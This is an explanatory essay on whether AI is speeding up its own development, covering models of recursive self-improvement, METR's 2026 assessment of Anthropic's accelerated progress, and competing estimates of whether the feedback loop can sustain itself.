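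In the simplified model, computer speed never becomes infinite if each generation takes some minimum time. Suppose that no generation can take less than three months, perhaps because factories can't produce new chips any faster. The first four doublings take 2, 1, 1/2 and 1/4 years, and every later one also takes a quarter of a year. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on, their speed grows exponentially, increasing 16-fold every year, whereas the first doubling took two years.

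Ord thinks a minimum like this is very likely, because the fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. An AI agent might redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but it will soon run out of useful changes if the model stays the same. Better training methods take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. Ord therefore expects growth in any intelligence explosion to start at today's exponential pace, speed up as AI shortens the generations, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off.

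Training is one of the slow steps. The research group Forethought looked at this problem in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), when training a leading model took about three months. Developers can use a doubling of training efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of training a better one. Forethought roughly estimated that software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled, and that shortening the training runs as well would require a sixth doubling, so acceleration would take about 20 per cent longer.

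The delay is larger if AI takes over research suddenly, while training runs are still long. In one of Forethought's simple models, software reaches infinity in about 5 months without retraining. With retraining, it takes about 16 months if the first run lasts 100 days, and about 10 months if it lasts 30. These results all assume that developers can keep shortening training runs forever. If Ord is right that training runs have a minimum length, retraining would prevent a true singularity, though progress could still accelerate for a long time before runs became that short.

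### Problems of measurement

So far *A* has been a number on an unspecified scale, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence. On a logarithmic scale, like the one used for chess ratings, exponential growth becomes a straight line. Taking logarithms can therefore change whether growth looks faster than exponential, but it can't remove a singularity, because if *A* becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm.

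Some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose a system makes one mistake in 10 tasks, then one in 100, then one in 1,000, and finally none. The average number of tasks between mistakes goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000 to infinity, while the share of correct answers goes from 90 per cent to 99, 99.9 and 100. Ord thinks there is a similar weakness in METR's widely used "time horizon", which measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, but it might still be bad at learning from few examples or having original ideas.

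Capability could also level off for many reasons besides a limit to intelligence itself. Silicon chips or neural networks might improve as far as they can, or there might be no training data for some skills. An explosion could stop well short of the all-knowing machine that some discussions assume, so we can't work out how capable AI would end up being just from knowing that it had improved explosively.

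No one can confirm a singularity from a short run of data either. Suppose capability grows by 10, 20 and then 30 per cent in successive months. Capability would stay finite however long this pattern continued, even though the early months look like the start of a singularity. After a year, it would be about 310 times its starting level. Ord counts an exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as limited evidence against it, because the exponent could change later. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, which the companies can measure in days without agreeing on a scale for intelligence.

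### Acceleration without a singularity

Ord's theorem makes it very hard to defend the boldest claim about RSI, that capability could become infinite in a finite time, because this would require generation times to approach zero. Advocates lose little by giving up this claim, since hardly anyone in the field expected it to come true. Self-sustaining acceleration doesn't have this requirement, so a sceptic who rules out such a singularity still has to argue separately against acceleration.

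Progress could also be dangerously fast without continuing to accelerate, for instance if AI made research permanently ten times faster but the curve of progress otherwise kept its shape. Ord worries that safety research, company decisions and public understanding would not keep up.

Even a loop below the threshold could have a large effect, because the supply of researchers would jump when AI first became able to do the work. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought guesses that this jump might cut the time software efficiency takes to double from about six months to one or two. Suppose the doubling time falls to one month. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.9, each doubling then takes 23 per cent longer than the last. Progress slows from the start, but it takes nine doublings, or about two years, to fall back to the old pace. By then software is about 500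 times as efficient, compared with 16 times if the old pace had continued.

A sceptic can therefore be right that the loop is too weak to sustain itself but wrong to conclude that little will change. That conclusion also requires evidence that the initial jump will be small or that progress will slow much sooner. An advocate who predicts self-sustaining acceleration has to show that the loop is above the threshold and give a reason to expect it to stay there.

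## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies hold most of the data that could show how much AI is speeding up its own development. Until late 2026, outsiders relied mainly on figures that the companies chose to publish, such as the share of their code that AI writes. Anthropic then let METR examine its internal records, and METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This is the best evidence so far of such a speedup, though outsiders can check only part of it.

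### METR's study of Anthropic

METR published the study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. Its staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and saw internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

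METR didn't expect to find a clear acceleration in AI progress. Research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power, so it reasoned that some other input would have to grow very fast to produce one.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a commenter who redrew METR's chart, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. A steady rise on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the length of the tasks AI can complete, so a faster rise means that this length is doubling more quickly.

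A confidence interval reflects how much the scores scatter around a trend. It doesn't cover doubts about whether the index measures the right thing, so METR's overall judgement is less precise. Most of the team think Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

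The team based this judgement on more than the index, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that it submitted a report of about 100 pages and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

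Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered this complaint in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Anthropic promised to publish its own analysis within weeks.

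Anthropic's earlier estimates were already close to METR's. Its public risk report in August described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. The agreement between METR and Anthropic is reassuring, but it is not independent confirmation, because both worked from Anthropic's data.

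### Whether progress really doubled

The estimated speedup depends on which models the analysis includes. Anthropic reported a speedup of 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across all the alternative analyses that METR tried.

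80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a more specific objection from Ord. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and a bigger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. That jump makes the overall trend look steep even if progress before and after it was slower. For example, if 8 of the 29 points gained in a year came from the jump, the other 21 would be only 1.4 times the old pace of 15 points a year. Ord's estimate, after allowing for Mythos, is also about 1.4 times.

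dprkay tried fitting a jump and a change of slope together. The pace after Mythos then came out at 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 if the change of slope began ten weeks later, to allow time for researchers to start benefiting from the model. A large jump would therefore reduce the speedup without removing it. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left unredacted. If so, Ord's criticism weakens the public case more than METR's own, but nobody outside can tell how much stronger the private case is.

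METR's estimate of the speedup also fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 when it compared Anthropic with its rivals by including models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or that the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

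The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), thinks that Anthropic may just have sped up later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models didn't speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a further doubling across the industry, the best models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but they aren't. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports the first part of this account. It found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models.

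METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the fast progress of late 2025, but argues that they don't explain why progress is still fast a year later. However, OpenAI's faster trend after 2024 also lasted, and coding agents were too weak at the time to explain it. A new training method can evidently keep producing gains for a long time, so it is only weak evidence for AI's role that Anthropic's speedup lasted. METR needs its other evidence to rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, and most of that evidence is redacted.

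The estimated speedup also depends on the baseline. METR says that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the speedup look larger. If the company's normal pace were 20 points a year instead of 15, a gain of 29 would be a speedup of about 1.45.

All these figures come from tasks with results that are easy to grade, so the index could exaggerate progress on messier work. It could also miss some progress, because Anthropic's models are starting to run out of room to improve on many of the benchmarks. METR notes that AI's improvement on mathematics benchmarks hasn't sped up much, although AI has recently begun solving famous open problems.

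### How much of the speedup is due to AI

The most obvious alternative cause is computing power. Anthropic uses more of it every year to train models, but it was already doing so before October 2025. For training compute to explain the steeper line, it would have had to start growing faster. METR saw the company's internal figures and is confident that this didn't happen.

This finding only partly answers Ord. A company can increase its training compute steadily from year to year but use it unevenly, training several modest models and then one very large one. dprkay points out that if Mythos was in line with the long-run trend, some of the other recent models were probably below the trend.

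METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speedup. If that is right and Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would then be speeding up its progress by a factor of about 1.7.

Some of the reasons for the 80 per cent figure are public. The speedup began around the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Researchers also told METR that Claude had sped up their areas a great deal, and one said that people found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which worked. But two of the eleven researchers METR quotes also credited hiring, and one of them ranked it first. Another favoured a cause that Anthropic redacted, saying only that it wasn't AI. The public evidence makes it likely that AI contributed, but it isn't enough to tell whether AI's share was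 80 per cent or 40.

The staff mostly described AI as an assistant. METR reports that AI can't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers see early signs that this could change soon.

### Why people misjudge how much AI helps them

Anthropic's staff give much higher figures for their own work. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the median researcher said in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity, and the average estimate for Mythos Preview was fourfold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, staff using the best internal model put the gain at about twelvefold, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

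METR regards the October figure as very weak evidence because it came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little thought. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had already complained that the company's staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse. *My picture of the present in AI* gave an outside estimate in the spring that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year.

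METR had good reason to distrust such answers. In early 2025 it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with AI.

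That trial tested tools that are now far out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presents new data suggesting that more recent models do make developers materially faster. However, the follow-up trial's figures are unreliable because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others kept certain tasks out of the study. One told METR they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

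Leaving one task out of a trial can distort the measured speedup. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each by hand and 4 with AI, plus one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total from 60 hours to 34, making the developer almost 1.8 times as fast. If the developer leaves out the last task, the total falls from 40 hours to 32, and the measured speedup is only 1.25. Trials that people can avoid therefore tend to understate the benefit of AI, whereas self-reports tend to overstate it.

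In METR's May 2026 survey of AI use, respondents thought that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, and METR suspects this is because they had its earlier trial in mind.

Even an accurate estimate of individual productivity wouldn't show how much faster a company is progressing. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, explains the connection in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). If extra training compute and better methods each used to supply half of the progress, then doubling the overall rate without faster growth in computing power would require better methods to supply three times as much as before.

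If experiments and researchers matter equally in finding those methods, and the supply of chips for experiments doesn't grow any faster, researchers would have to get nine times as much done to find improvements three times as fast. Cotra gets four to nine times under a range of assumptions, and raises that to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easiest ideas sooner. So researchers could be right that they work ten times as fast even though the company's progress has only doubled. But Cotra's calculation starts from METR's doubling, so its rough agreement with the twelvefold estimate doesn't confirm either number.

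### What the companies' own figures count

Companies often report code output, partly because code is easy to count. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and it helped the company's typical engineer merge eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says that output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer.

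Anthropic also says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. A line of code counts the same whether it fixes a training run or changes a button on a website. Engineers also still have to direct and review the work. The figures are good evidence that people at Anthropic now write software differently, but they can't show how much sooner the next model will arrive.

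Another Anthropic figure measures research more directly. 80,000 Hours reports that Claude did almost none of the company's research work from beginning to end at the start of 2026, and about a quarter by August. People still supervised that work. The share also doesn't measure how important the work was, since a hundred routine experiments may matter less than one decision about how to train the next model.

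OpenAI has published more about how its staff use AI. dprkay reads its charts as showing that spending on AI use by its heavier users doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026. A researcher at the 90th percentile of spending reached about $7,500 a day. Spending reflects how much AI the researchers use but doesn't measure how much they benefit from it.

OpenAI's data on completed work are less dramatic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds that the length of real research tasks AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. This is a good reason not to extend benchmark trends directly to everyday research. But the forecasts were very steep, so growth could fall short of them and still be fast. Naam also had no comparable data from Anthropic.

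*AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that in November OpenAI also published a record of how its pretraining had improved and invited other companies to do the same. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI measured it by perplexity, which is lower when the predictions are better. This measure has the advantage of not depending on a changing set of benchmarks. It would show whether progress in pretraining is speeding up, but not why, and it leaves out the later training that has driven much of the recent progress.

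AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is one of the clearest examples of AI directly improving AI. It uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a way to run an important calculation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent. Engineers could time the old and new code, so the cause of the speedup is not in doubt. But the gain is small. If algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, 1 per cent is worth about three days of normal progress. AlphaEvolve also needs a result that a computer can score, so it is well suited to speeding up code but poorly suited to choosing what to research.

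### Which rung of the ladder this reaches

These findings firmly establish weak recursion, the first rung, and suggest that the feedback is substantial. By METR's estimate, Anthropic would lose a large part of its current pace if it had to work without AI, and Yudkowsky's test uses that loss to distinguish a strong feedback loop from a weak one. Even if AI's true share of the speedup is well below 80 per cent, the effect is much larger than AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent.

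The evidence doesn't show strong recursion. In the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, suspects that the "well-specified tasks" on which Anthropic's models have improved so quickly are very often specified by human researchers, following goals that managers have set. He sees almost no evidence of strong recursion in either company's data. METR's finding that AI mainly assists people is consistent with his view. The quarter of research that Claude does from beginning to end is a step towards strong recursion, but carrying out supervised projects is still far from planning and building a successor.

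Self-sustaining acceleration is harder to judge, because it requires progress to keep speeding up while outside inputs stay fixed, and Anthropic's inputs were growing. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Ball points out that Anthropic also needs computing power to run the models that write its code, design its experiments and produce training data. Every leading company has greatly increased this inference compute since METR's baseline period.

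Ball's objection means that Anthropic may have bought part of the speedup with spending that can't keep growing at the same rate. The speedup is no less real for that, and AI may still have caused it, because a company gets more work out of AI by running more copies of a model, much as it gets more work out of people by hiring. If OpenAI's true costs are a tenth of the $7,500 a day, a heavy user costs about $190,000 over a working year of 250 days. Three more doublings would bring that to $1.5 million. Cheaper or more efficient models could offset the rise, and if AI found those savings, they would be part of the feedback loop.

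The shape of the trend is also inconclusive. METR's chart has one straight line before October 2025 and a steeper one after it, which is consistent with a single change of pace, whereas continued acceleration would produce an upward curve. dprkay suspects that progress is still accelerating, with a speedup of about 1.5 for much of 2026 that has recently risen to about 2, and METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further. With so few models and such large margins of error, a curve and two straight lines fit the scores about equally well. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in that conclusion.

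## The view that the loop is real but too weak to sustain itself

AI can speed up AI research without causing self-sustaining acceleration. A company might double its pace of research with AI's help and still have to add chips and staff every year to maintain it. Several people who have studied the AI companies' figures think this is happening now. Lambert calls it "lossy self-improvement" in his post on Interconnects. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer who is usually optimistic about technology, has estimated how far the loop falls short of sustaining itself.

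### Naam's estimate

In a September 2026 guest post for the newsletter Noahpinion, Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects that it will eventually do so without people. But he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

A loop sustains itself if each gain in capability enables enough extra research to produce another gain at least as large. Naam estimates that each new gain is only a tenth to a fifth the size of the one before. If a company gains ten points of progress from new chips, the loop adds one or two more, then a fraction of a point, and then ever smaller amounts, for a total of about 11 to 12.5 points.

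Part of Naam's case in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* is that OpenAI seems to have gained little from a huge increase in its use of AI. Its researchers used 124 times as many tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments each. A 124-fold rise is about seven doublings, so each doubling of AI use went with only about 7 per cent more experiments.

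That comparison probably makes the agents look worse than they are. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* (2026), the 124-fold rise began in December, and the median researcher was still using coding agents sparingly at the start of the year. The rise therefore started from a low base, which made such a large multiple easier to reach. Agents also write code and analyse results, which a count of experiments leaves out. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked the rise in experiments partly to a larger supply of chips, so the agents may not account for all of it.

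Naam doesn't think full automation would solve the problem, because AIs doing the research would face the same diminishing returns as human researchers. He doubts they could escape those diminishing returns without a major conceptual breakthrough. He still expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with nearly any other technology.

### The rising price of progress

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar view by looking at costs. According to Noahpinion's summary of their work, AI progress has sped up, but each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

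If each step costs more than the last, progress should slow once budgets stop growing, unless AI itself offsets the rising cost. We can't tell from total spending whether it will, because the costs that matter to the loop are moving in opposite directions. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* cites Epoch AI's estimates that the cost of training a leading model has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, while the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. So each new advance gets more expensive, but a company can run many more copies of last year's model for the same money. Some of that fall in price comes from competition between sellers, so a company's own costs may fall more slowly.

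OpenAI's recent figures fit the pattern that Garicano and Imas describe. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, 62 per cent more than in September. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that the agents' daily working time rose elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher. Yet progress on OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has averaged 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024. The comparison is rough, because the periods overlap and the two versions of the index may not match, but it shows no sign of the doubling that METR found at Anthropic.

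### How much one extra point must bring

Cunningham and colleagues set out a similar estimate number by number. They measure capability in ECI points and ask how much one extra point helps in finding the next. The strength of the loop is the product of three quantities:

- The gain in research effort per point. Research effort here combines people, AI agents and the chips that run experiments.
- The return to research, which is how much more efficient algorithms eventually become when research effort rises by 1 per cent. In the data they use, efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
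- The response of capability to efficiency, which is about 6.5. Epoch AI's data show how models' scores rise with training compute, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms help as much as more chips. A 1 per cent rise in efficiency is then worth about 0.065 points, and a doubling about 4.5.

Suppose that a model one point better raises research effort by 15 per cent. With a return of 1, algorithms become 15 per cent more efficient than they would have been. Multiplying 0.15 by 6.5 gives about one point, so the loop has replaced the point it started with. If *x* is the gain in research effort per point, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

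1 × 6.5 × *x* > 1, or *x* > 1/6.5, which is about 15 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. To meet the condition, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the real gain, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent a point. Each point then leads to a little under 0.6 of a further point, so the loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself. To do so over the whole period, it would have had to make research roughly ten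 times as productive.

### The weakest numbers

Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on the gain in research effort per point. The fourfold figure comes from staff reports about their own work, and the paper calls it very likely an overestimate. The staff were also describing Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from a different model. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the co-authors, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

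The loop could also have been too weak on average over the 16 points but strong enough to sustain itself by the end of them. Suppose that the first eight points brought no gain, which would fit METR's early trial of AI coding tools, and the next eight brought the whole fourfold gain. The recent gain would then be about 19 per cent a point, above the threshold.

The return to research is also less certain than a round figure of 1 suggests. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary enormously, and the threshold moves with them. This table keeps the growth of research inputs at threefold a year and changes only the growth of efficiency:

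| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

All five rates come from studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The lowest three cover only pretraining, and the highest two cover the whole process of developing a model. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a gain of 9 per cent a point is already more than enough to sustain the loop. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower the return again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

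### Why Naam's figure is lower

Cunningham and colleagues' 9 per cent is closer to an upper limit than to a best guess, because they treat a fourfold gain in staff productivity as a fourfold gain in research as a whole, though they acknowledge that people are only one input. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If a company divides its budget sensibly, a 1 per cent increase in an input raises output by roughly that input's share of the cost, which for staff is a third of 1 per cent. Making staff four times as productive then multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6, the cube root of four.

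Over 16 points that is 2.9 per cent a point, about a fifth of what the loop needs to sustain itself. If the staff overestimated their gain and AI only doubled their productivity, the result is 1.4 per cent a point, about an eleventh. These shortfalls, by factors of about 5 and 11, are close to Naam's range of 5 to 10, though he calls that range a tentative calibration and may have arrived at it differently. The example still shows that people can accept the same equation and disagree by a factor of six.

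OpenAI's staff survey supports the lower figures. OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep access to leading coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. That trade implies that 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, so each person with agents is worth about 1.7 without. In a separate question, the median answer was 30 per cent of the team's computing power. These are still opinions, but people may answer more carefully when asked what they would sacrifice than when asked how much faster they feel.

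### What could weaken the loop further

All these calculations treat the loop's strength as fixed while AI improves. In practice, extra AI labour will be worth less if something else runs short.

Chips for experiments are the most obvious possible bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu's model showed that a shortage of them could prevent an explosion. They also tried to measure how easily labour can replace experiments, using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. Part of the difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments must get bigger as models do. If researchers can test an idea on a small model and trust the result, a fixed stock of chips will support a growing number of useful experiments as algorithms improve. If they have to test it at close to full size, the number of experiments those chips can support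 will fall as models grow.

A shortage of chips for training could also weaken the loop by making better algorithms less useful. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that pretraining algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many improvements therefore seem to help only in very large training runs. In the extreme case, an AI system could discover a much better training method and gain nothing until its developer had bought enough chips to use it. More hopefully, researchers may have looked for methods suited to large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, they might look for different methods and find them.

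Data could limit the loop in the same way. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues in the Transformer article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that much of the knowledge behind AI research exists only in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has run yet. Even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, Reed thinks it would take months to collect enough recordings, the first attempt to train on them would fail, and delays like these would add several years to a takeoff. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says that work already depends on a few human experts.

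Tom Davidson of Forethought replies that much more efficient learning must be possible, because people learn from a tiny fraction of the data that AI now uses. A teenager, for example, can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Companies also spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson expects the market to overcome any shortage. The example of the teenager shows that such learning is possible, but it doesn't show how long AI would take to discover the method. Davidson's argument is strongest for mathematics and coding, where a computer can check a model's answers and keep the correct ones as new training data. Much of AI research is coding, so a shortage of data might slow AI's spread into other work more than it slows the loop.

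Some parts of AI development also have little room left for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's maximum speed, even a much more intelligent AI could only double its speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so progress could come in spurts that end when the easiest parts are nearly perfect and the rest have hardly changed.

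### Estimates at or above the threshold

Other researchers using similar equations have found an explosion more likely, mainly because they consider what happens after AI has taken over much more of the research.

Writing for Forethought in 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared the pace of software progress with the growing number of researchers behind it, and found that returns are probably high enough for progress to accelerate once AI does all the work. Because the number of AI researchers in their model grows in step with software efficiency, the loop's strength depends only on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues put that return at about 1, which would place a fully automated loop almost exactly at the threshold. Much of the gap between 9 and 15 per cent may therefore exist because AI still does only part of the research, and could close as AI takes over the rest.

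Naam objects to the assumption that more AI researchers produce proportionately more research. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, and Chan and colleagues assume that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. Naam reviews experiments in which large teams of agents made much smaller gains on hard problems. If results grow only as the fifth root of the number of agents, doubling the results takes 32 times as many agents, and in some experiments the gains flattened even faster.

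This is a serious objection to simply counting AI researchers, but experiments on teamwork may understate what the agents could do, because they measure how much extra agents help with the same problem. A company has thousands of separate improvements to look for and can give each one to a different agent. Naam grants that agents working in parallel can solve many problems faster. His objection is stronger the more progress depends on a few hard conceptual breakthroughs rather than many small gains.

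An explosion requires AI both to become efficient enough and to take on new tasks quickly enough, so Tadepalli estimated the two separately. A return above 1 means that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the quantity being measured. The estimated return is 3.45 for taking on new tasks, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Both estimates are above the threshold of 1, but the one for efficiency is only barely above it.

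Tadepalli tested the effect of this uncertainty by running the model many times with each input drawn at random from its plausible range. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of the runs. The speed of efficiency progress mattered most. None of the runs in the fifth with the slowest progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out shortages of chips for experiments and training, so the true chance is probably lower than 49 per cent if the rest of the model is right.

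Tadepalli's result is compatible with Naam's, because Naam estimates how strong the loop is now, while Tadepalli estimates how strong it would eventually become if AI kept taking on research tasks at its recent pace. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the loop to strengthen. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when language models were useless for research.

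The latest reports from Anthropic's staff give a rough idea of how close the threshold might be. In October they said the company's best internal model helped them twice as much as Mythos 5 had a few months earlier. If the models were three months apart and capability was rising at 29 points a year, the help doubled over about seven points, which is growth of about 10 per cent per point. If the models were two months apart, the growth was about 15 per cent per point. But METR considers these staff estimates very weak evidence, and allowing for the other inputs to research would lower both figures considerably.

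### What METR's finding changes

A loop far too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress for as long as outside inputs keep growing, so METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled doesn't refute the view that the loop is too weak. Suppose that new chips and staff alone would bring 15 points a year, and that each point leads to another half a point through the loop. The 15 points lead to 7.5 more, then 3.75, and so on, for a total of 30. That is close to Anthropic's recent 29 points a year, even though this loop has only half the strength it needs to sustain itself. If the company stopped adding chips and staff, progress would gradually slow down.

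If each point leads to a further fraction *s* of a point, and *s* is below 1, the pace eventually settles at 1/(1 − *s*) times what it would have been without the loop. Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2 implies a speedup of between 1.1 and 1.25. METR's best guess is that AI has made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, which implies that *s* is about 0.4. Ord's estimate of the whole speedup is lower, and if the same share of it is due to AI, *s* is a little over 0.2. METR's estimate is therefore a good reason to think that Naam's figure is too low for Anthropic, though it may still fit OpenAI, where a 17 per cent faster pace implies an *s* of about 0.15.

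This calculation can't rule out a stronger loop, because it assumes that the pace has already settled. A loop above the threshold would also double the pace of progress before making it much faster still. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to know whether progress keeps speeding up while growth in chips, staff and spending on AI agents does not.

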